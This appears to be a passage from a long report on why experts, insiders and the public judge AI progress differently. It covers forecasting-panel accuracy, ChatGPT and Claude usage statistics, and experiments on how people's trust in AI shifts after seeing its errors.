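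The experts disagreed widely in 2025, which their medians don't show. A quarter of them gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave 95% and the least confident tenth gave 10%.

### Earlier forecasts about exams and programming

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was mainly about threats to humanity but also included forecasts of AI progress. The first accuracy results, published in September 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages).

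LEAP's experts made the same mistake three years later, after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 and after watching models beat one benchmark after another. In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

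The forecast missed by only about three problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that the relevant set held just 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. The four leading models had earlier solved one problem each, three different ones in total, and GPT-5.2 added two that none of them had solved. Three extra problems are not much evidence of a transformation in AI, but they show how quickly a forecast can go wrong when progress on a small test comes in jumps.

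### Company leaders and everyone else

Heads of AI companies generally expect faster progress than LEAP's experts do. A reader's summary of the panel's launch announcement described industry leaders as "far more optimistic" than either the experts or the public. Few of their statements are exact enough to score, but one from January 2025 comes close. The head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium problems, and gave a timeframe of "a year or year and a half". The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the physics of fluids. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to any of the seven.

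The year and a half ended in July 2026, four months before a rival company produced the Riemann proof. That proof doesn't count as a success for the claim, which was about DeepMind and Navier–Stokes. But the claim was a far better guide than the Clay president's to how soon AI would matter to such problems. Many of LEAP's low forecasters ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, which is usually sensible but misled them in this case.

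Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested two or three people and about two and a half years, Altman thought AI could do it sooner. LEAP's version of the question was more demanding, requiring three companies, each with at most five full-time employees and a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert expected this by the end of 2032 and the superforecasters by 2033. The public, for once the most bullish group, expected it by 2031, though a company's valuation depends on investors' enthusiasm as well as on AI.

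LEAP's experts and the most confident insiders differ widely on when AI will become highly capable. Wave 8 defined artificial general intelligence as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Nine in ten Anthropic employees expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That is a lower bar, because an AI could make such a discovery without outperforming professionals in every desk job, but the two groups probably still have different expectations for the coming decade.

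### Capability or its effects

Two people may agree completely about what AI will be able to do but expect it to have different effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) considers first how fast AI will advance, and then how those advances would affect growth, productivity, employment and inequality. The study covers economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. It is National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046, by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania.

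The separation matters because a single growth forecast combines how likely rapid AI progress is with how much growth it would bring, so people who disagree about both can give the same forecast. Suppose Ada gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects the economy to grow by 10% a year if it comes. Ben gives it an 80% chance but expects only 4% growth. Both expect 2% growth without it. Ada's average forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%, and Ben's is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6%.

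Statisticians can divide the disagreement in a large group in a similar way. If *G* is forecast growth and *S* is the capability scenario, the total variance of *G* equals Var(E[*G*|*S*]) + E[Var(*G*|*S*)]. The first term comes from differences between scenarios, so it is large when people are unsure how capable AI will become and expect its capability to affect growth. The second is the variation that remains when everyone assumes the same scenario, so it reflects beliefs about the economy.

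LEAP's figures suggest that people can agree about near-term capability and still differ a good deal about AI's effects. In Wave 8, the three groups' forecasts of the 2026 horizon were within half an hour of one another, but 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to benefit the country over 20 years, against 42% of the public. Benefit differs from economic growth, and the horizon is only one narrow measure of capability. But an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may still accept METR's chart, and the Riemann proof does not make that forecast wrong.

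### A question that mixed up votes and probabilities

The most serious published criticism of LEAP concerns a question in its first wave. The panel was shown scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no matching option, and labelling such a scenario "slow" might have raised everyone's expectations.

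One LEAP author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some of them had thought the slow scenario was already reality. Later events have not settled the argument, because the scenario combines too many developments. In it, AI rarely produces novel solutions to difficult problems in 2030, which was out of date by November 2026. But when the critic checked in December 2025, forecasts on the website Metaculus put the arrival of the scenario's household robots in mid-2032.

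The critic's later objection was more damaging. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, but nobody can calculate the second number from the first. By early December 2025 the institute had rewritten its report and launch announcement, which now describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists. The correction doesn't affect the Millennium Prize forecasts, which were ordinary probabilities, or the time horizon forecasts, which were hours and dates.

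Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also criticizes the institute's summaries. It argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, and that the full Wave 5 report was more nuanced than the institute's post about it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

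### Which way the errors ran

Nearly all the scored forecasts about tasks that a computer can check were too low. Experts and superforecasters underestimated results on the 2022 tournament's exam benchmarks, and experts underestimated them on hard programming. Those two groups and the public all guessed too low on software tasks and the Millennium problems. Working closely with the measurements did not prevent the error. Cotra, now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, and the working-week horizon reported in November is right at the upper edge of what she had thought likely.

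Forecasts about real work, by contrast, have overestimated progress. Naam also compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times those of either company. His extrapolation of METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, while the ratios he reports imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Like his other multiples, the exact figures depend on a disputed conversion, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap.

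The superforecasters are on course to be the least wrong about eight-hour software tasks, and they revised their views the most. AI kept beating forecasts in the nine months between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Over that period, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The ratings of experts who answered both times moved by 0.20, and the public's moved by only 0.07. The public's forecasts were no worse than the experts' on the Riemann hypothesis and only slightly worse for the end of 2026. The public's largest probable error is expecting software progress to nearly stop after that.

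## Records of which models people use, and for what

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave two reasons for the perception gap. The first is that many people tried a free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes and haven't revised their view of AI since. The second is that even people who pay $200 a month for the strongest models will see only modest progress if they use them for search, writing and advice, because the dramatic gains have come in programming, mathematics and research. The people who are astonished both pay for the best agents and work in those fields.

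Karpathy thinks each group is right about what it has seen. He contrasts OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions in Instagram videos, with its coding agent, Codex, which can "go off for 1 hour to coherently restructure an entire code base" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But his evidence was the posts in his own social media feed. AI companies' usage records are a better test because they show how many people use the strongest models and what they use them for.

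### Why programming improved faster than advice

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For a programming problem, a company can have a model write ten solutions and run each one against a set of tests. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of the ten pass, the average score is 0.2. In one common method, training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how far it scored above or below the average, so each pass counts as +0.8 and each failure as −0.2. Nobody has to read the code, so the company can repeat this on an enormous number of problems.

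Advice on whether to change jobs has no such test. The company can pay people or use another model to grade the answers, but people are slow and often disagree, and both people and models may reward answers that only sound wise.

Karpathy's other reason is that programming tools are worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to them. He gives no figures for how companies divide their staff. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and employers will pay a good deal for a tool their staff use for half the working week.

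Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggests that personal conversations may become valuable to OpenAI through advertising. That would give the company a reason to improve everyday answers. But advertisers pay for attention, and OpenAI could also hold it in ways other than giving good advice.

### Who pays, and who runs agents

Few people use the strongest models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about 5.6%. The figure for weekly users was probably out of date by then, because OpenAI had reached 900 million in late February, according to CTV News, and at the end of July it counted over a billion users across all its products. The share who paid may therefore have been nearer 5%.

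Even fewer people use agents. When Karpathy wrote his post, the latest public count for Codex was 1.6 million weekly users, which Fortune (2026) had reported in March. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at over 5 million in June. By 30 September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer product for professional tasks, together had over 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer conference.

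| OpenAI users in 2026 | Number | Approximate share of weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, March | 1.6 million | 0.2% |
| Codex, June | 5 million | 0.5% |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, September | 35 million | 3% |
| Paying subscribers, July | 50 million | 5% to 6% |

Part of the jump between June and September comes from counting a second product, and the table leaves out people who use only other companies' agents, such as Claude Code. Karpathy's description still fitted April better than it fits December. In March, ChatGPT had more than 500 users for every Codex user. By September, it had about 34 for every user of the two agent products. The newcomers are also less technical. In June, developers were the largest group on Codex, but other office workers made up about 20% of users and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast.

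About 97% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't use OpenAI's agent products, and about half of American adults don't use a chatbot at all.

### Defaults, previews and unreleased models

Many people with access to a stronger model do not use it. In August 2025, Sam Altman reported a rise in daily use of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The share of users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who were already paying for access to them. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 and replaced a menu of models with a system that could switch to reasoning by itself. Willison (2025) pointed out that the earlier figures show how few people had ever used the menu to move up from GPT-4o, the old default.

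The new default reached more people in days than the menu had in months, but it did not reach every part of ChatGPT. In April 2026 Willison noticed that voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, so a person could get an older model by asking a question aloud than by typing it. He thought few people would guess this, since the AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest.

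The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that paying users of the chat site switched from the default model, Sonnet, to Opus for about half of their conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Opus was then Anthropic's strongest class of model. They used it for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Using Sonnet for educational tasks may be sensible, since it can already handle most homework and Opus uses up a subscriber's allowance faster.

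How much people delegate to AI varies with the product as well as the model. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Claude Code users also left more of the decisions to the AI, by an average of 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, but only one typed request in Claude Code. Two people can therefore use the same model for the same job and form different ideas of how much it can do alone.

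A few people get access to models before the paying public does. OpenAI first released Sol as a restricted preview for trusted partners and selected organisations. Axios describes an "insider class" that tests systems other people can only read about. Anthropic's Mythos models are open only to selected organisations, and in June 2026 US export controls took Fable, a related model sold to the public, offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. People who rely on public products may therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to price.

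Karpathy is right about the facts behind his access argument. Most people use free products, and many who pay keep the default model. But that doesn't show that these habits lower their opinion of AI, since the public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about today's AI in the August survey.

### What people ask chatbots to do

The best-known evidence on what people use AI for is a 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, which found that 27% of use worldwide was for work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, uses that figure as its benchmark. It found that personal conversations made up between 55% and 64% of the total in each country, and that the share was rising in all four. Health and wellness was the most common personal use in all four. Other common personal uses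 varied by country and included religious questions in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil.

Axios reported the same movement in OpenAI's own data, with work messages on consumer ChatGPT falling steadily as a share of all messages from July 2024 to December 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* listed practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something, such as an edited document or an analysis. Outside work, they most often asked it questions.

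*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified only 9% of the conversations in its sample as technical help, and nearly all of those were for work. The sample leans towards work and is not typical of worldwide use, where practical guidance accounts for 28.8% of conversations, twice the share in the Australian sample.

Karpathy's second claim fits these records well, since most consumer use is in the areas where he thinks progress has been least visible. But the records exclude many of the people he was contrasting with ordinary users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which Chatterji and Cunningham help to produce, covers accounts that individuals manage, but not company accounts or Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understates technical and business use. Some of the decline in work messages may come from workers moving their harder tasks to Codex or company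 accounts.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Anthropic's chat site rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. This was partly because more casual users had joined and students were on holiday, but also because programmers were moving their coding from the chat site to Claude Code. The chat records increasingly cover the work of people who don't use agents, so they are a fair guide to what those people see but don't represent AI use as a whole well.

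These figures count messages rather than people, so a person who sends a hundred messages a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends one. If heavy users devote a larger share of their messages to work, as seems likely, the typical user's mix of tasks is even more personal than the averages suggest.

### Experienced users attempt harder tasks

People's mix of tasks changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a user had ever tried, so the total could not fall.

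Anthropic's March index has stronger evidence because it covers success as well as variety. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, against 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. The education needed to understand a user's request rose by almost a year for each year since signing up. Longer-term users were more common among people doing AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while newer users more often wanted a haiku, a sports score or ideas for party food.

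The veterans also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points. Some of that difference could come from choosing tasks that Claude does well, so Anthropic compared veterans and newcomers within narrow categories of task, such as valuing a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points, or about 4 when the analysis also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

This modestly supports the idea that people learn to get more out of AI. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the user might have disagreed. The early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. Even if practice explains the full 4 points, the advantage is small. The change in what people attempt probably affects their view of AI more, because someone who only asks for sports scores can't discover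 that a model can revise a manuscript.

### A working day inside Anthropic

Anthropic's October report on its own workplace shows a task mix at the opposite extreme. In the research division, AI agents worked 19 hours for every employee hour in August, about three times the ratio for the whole company, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the report. The ratio gives some idea of what the staff work with all day, although an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. In a survey a year earlier, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work (Anthropic, 2025).

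*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from an employee's description of the job. In Claude sessions, 80% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for a person to respond. Building ways to track agents and checking on their progress took up 22% of employees' interactive sessions, up from 10%. These employees are more likely to worry about keeping up with the AI than about whether it can do the task.

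Engineers' code commits, the batches of changes they save to a shared program, also rose about fivefold between December 2025 and the summer. Because an agent can inflate that count by splitting one change into ten, Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They found that the adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. This is some evidence of quality, but poor code can survive if nobody has time to read it. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, and they may have done so just as they began projects that needed a lot of code.

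Staff start on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. An employee who takes on a harder task each time the last one becomes easy sees the limit of AI's ability move every few months. Someone who asks for the same kind of recipe each week would see almost no change in that time, even if they used the same models as the employee.

Some of this heavy use may not be worthwhile. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, and a person under that pressure may give an agent work that would have been quicker to do by hand. Outside researchers also questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it because it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Their doubts apply more to the report's implications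 for other companies than to whether Anthropic's staff spend their days working with agents.

### One new model, two task mixes

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much two reasonable people could disagree about AI just because they use it for different tasks. Carla uses AI to look things up, and Dan gives it long programming jobs. Both switch from last year's model to this year's on the same day, and each tries the new model on ten tasks.

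| Illustrative figures | Carla's ten information queries | Dan's ten long coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, old model | 90% | 20% |
| Success rate, new model | 94% | 80% |
| Expected successes, old model | 9 | 2 |
| Expected successes, new model | 9.4 | 8 |
| Expected gain | 0.4 | 6 |
| Chance of seeing more successes than before | 45% | 99.7% |

The last row assumes that each task succeeds or fails independently. If Carla asks each model ten questions, she has a 45% chance of getting more right answers from the new one, a 34% chance of getting the same number and a 21% chance of getting fewer. She would need to check about 700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At ten questions a week, that would take more than a year with each model. Dan will almost certainly notice an improvement within his first ten jobs.

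Carla can fairly conclude that the new model makes little difference to her work. She may still have benefited without noticing, since the wrong answers she gets have fallen from ten in a hundred to six, which would matter if she were asking about medicines. But she would be wrong to conclude that AI has stopped improving, because she has no evidence about long jobs, and the old model already succeeded nine times in ten on her task, which left little room for visible progress.

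Dan can conclude that he can now delegate and check work he used to do himself. If he decides that AI will soon do everyone's job, he is making Carla's mistake in the other direction. His tasks come with tests, which is partly why the model got better at them. He has learned nothing about how well it would settle a dispute between two employees. Epoch's trials on its own staff's work suggest that the leading models still fall short at tasks that depend on judgment.

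For someone who does both kinds of work, the success rate rises by 60*w* + 4(1 − *w*) percentage points, where *w* is the share of tasks that are long coding jobs rather than queries. If one task in ten is a long coding job, the rate rises by 9.6 points, 6 of which come from coding.

The example could also explain why Anthropic's staff and the public agree about the present but not about 2030. If asked how reliable AI is today, Carla would say 94% and Dan would say 80%. If asked how much better it will be in four years, Carla would expect little improvement because she has seen little so far, while Dan would expect a lot because he has seen reliability rise sharply. Real people may not reason this way, but if two groups did, their answers could be much like those in the survey.

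### Whether use changes beliefs

A usage log records what someone asked for and which model answered, but not what the person thinks of AI. To study both, Anthropic's June index linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, today and in a year. Those who more often handed over whole tasks gave higher estimates for both dates, as did those who ran more of their sessions in Claude Code or used Claude more for work.

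Karpathy's explanation predicts this pattern, but Anthropic gives two possible reasons for it. People who delegate whole tasks may learn from the results how much AI can do, or people who already think highly of AI may be more willing to delegate. The survey doesn't show which is right, because it compares different people over the same few weeks and does not follow anyone as their habits change.

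Some of the other results are hard to explain by use alone. People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and an understanding of the situation, and the most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. People's estimates may therefore fall with experience of a job and rise with experience of AI. A senior lawyer who doubts that AI can do her work might understand that work better than an engineer at Anthropic does, even if she knows less about the model.

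Expectations of progress varied much less. Software engineers and construction managers expected AI to take on roughly the same additional share of their work over the next year, although they gave different estimates of what it could do today. In the August survey of Anthropic's staff and the public, by contrast, the disagreement grew with the time horizon. The June survey asked people about their own jobs, while the August survey asked about eight standard tasks. The June survey also covered only people who use Claude regularly, so it excluded the sort of person Karpathy had in mind, who gave up on chatbots after one bad session in 2025. About 30% of its respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

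To test whether use changes beliefs, a company could offer a strong agent to a random half of several thousand free users and survey both halves before and after. Random assignment would keep enthusiasm from determining who got the better tool. It would also help to assign some users long technical jobs and others everyday questions. If estimates of AI capability rose among users given technical jobs but not among those given everyday questions, that would support the part of Karpathy's explanation about tasks much more strongly than any usage log can.

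## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people look at a few of its answers and guess from those how it would do elsewhere. Someone who gives up on ChatGPT after one bad session is making such a guess, and so is an engineer who watches an agent reorganise a large program and concludes that it could run a research project. Usage records don't show how people make these guesses, but in an experiment researchers can choose which answers people see and then compare their guesses with what the model does.

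### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. If *b*(*x*) is a person's first estimate for question *x*, and *b*(*x*|*x′*) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question *x′*, the change *b*(*x*|*x′*) − *b*(*x*) measures how much the person infers about one question from the model's answer to the other. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, for a total of 18,972 judgments. The questions came from 79 tests covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

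For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change it. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, the model correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It predicts that a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, and a right answer has a 32% chance. In one example, if an AI gets a basic question about colour right, people's estimate of its chemistry rises little, but if it gets the question wrong, their estimate probably falls.

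These guesses matter because they determine what people use AI for. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user may get more wrong answers, because someone who sees it solve multivariable problems may trust it with single-variable ones too.

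The researchers tested eight language models for this problem, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. For each question they calculated *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is a person's confidence in the model, *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much it matters to distrust wrong answers. They then divided the total by the best possible score. With α at 1, which suits a user who relies on AI whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, it had the lowest, 0.379.

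Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the strict setting, the best model scored 0.392, and all eight models were within little more than 0.01 of each other. The confidence figures were also the small language model's predictions of what people would think, not the views of people who had used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer, especially the finding that mistakes change their minds more than successes do.

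### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

Some of an AI's mistakes may affect people's judgement of it more than others. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people expect AI to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. This is a sensible way to judge a person. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils get an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and weak pupils 20%, while on a hard problem they fail 40% and 80% of the time. A pupil who fails the easy sum is then 20 times as likely to be weak as strong, but one who fails the hard problem is only twice as likely. If a machine fails easy sums and hard problems equally often, however, failing an easy sum is no stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard problem.

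Dreyfuss and Raux tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success had no relation to how hard people found each problem. The researchers paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers accurately and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their estimates fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as estimates for a person did, so they did not treat it entirely like a human. But their opinion of its ability fell more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

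If people think of AI as simply good or bad, they may also use it for everything or nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. AI succeeded 66% of the time on both kinds of problem, while people succeeded 78% of the time on one kind and 23% on the other. With ten problems of each kind, giving the first kind to people and the second to AI produces 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 using only AI and 10.1 using only people. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When it appeared as a black box, 15% did.

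The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on the website ParentData. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw near misses, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, such as a response about baby food to the same car seat question. Other parents had rated both sets of answers as equally useless, but the stranger ones lowered participants' opinion of Dewey 80% more.

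Although the chatbot, Dewey, was very useful most of the time, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to it over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Afterwards, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, or about 6 people against 15. The evidence about actual use is therefore fragile, but the effect on what people chose is fairly solid.

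GPT-3.5's scores are out of date, and a current model would probably get nearly all of those school problems right. But people may well still assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, people predicted the choices that a later model, GPT-4o, would make on a person's behalf. The average prediction was much closer to what people themselves chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That experiment concerned preferences, though, and people might project their preferences onto AI without projecting their difficulties.

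### Losing trust after a mistake

Psychologists studied how people react to machines' mistakes well before chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies totaling about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. They could earn up to $10 for accuracy, and had to choose whether their earnings would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model.

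Before choosing, some participants saw how the model did on 15 past applicants, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies, but it made mistakes. Participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it do better than they did.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice suggesting 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half heard that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to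 149 on other people's. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

The two findings are compatible, because the people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Some participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also saw no results, and Logg and colleagues point out that they chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

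Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative and on the task. Most people trust their own judgment too much, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) describe research in which people avoided algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seemed subjective, though over a billion people use Google Maps to choose their route.

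Regular chatbot users are much like the participants who had watched the model fail. They have seen chatbots make mistakes, and they often compare a chatbot's work with what they could have done themselves. Someone who reads an AI-written answer on an unfamiliar subject is more like the people guessing a stranger's weight, and may accept the answer too readily.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested both ideas with a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

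More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of diagram made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a gap that chance could explain. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so a smaller effect remains possible. On a questionnaire, however, participants expected AI to be less useful after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones.

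At best, this partly supports Dreyfuss and Raux. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with strange weaknesses if the pattern is clear, as they do with calculators. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made any pattern easy to spot. A pattern is harder to spot for people who come across AI's failures one at a time, on unrelated tasks.

The bids were also surprisingly low, especially when the tool had worked best. Someone who has seen nine successes in ten, and expects the same again, should be willing to pay up to 45 cents for a chance at 50, but the average bid was 27. After five successes in ten, the average bid was 21 cents, much closer to the 25 that the record justified. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI.

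### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Professionals don't necessarily judge better. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithms' advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. The best-known experiment on expert users found the opposite error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run at METR with 16 developers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between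 February and June 2025.

| Effect of allowing AI on time per task | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even at the lower end they were wrong to think AI had sped them up. They had done the work themselves and recorded their own times, so neither inexperience with programming nor lack of access to AI explains the mistake.

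The setting was unusual because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, which favors people who already know the code. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

By early 2026, that second warning seemed justified. METR had started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on how long tasks took.

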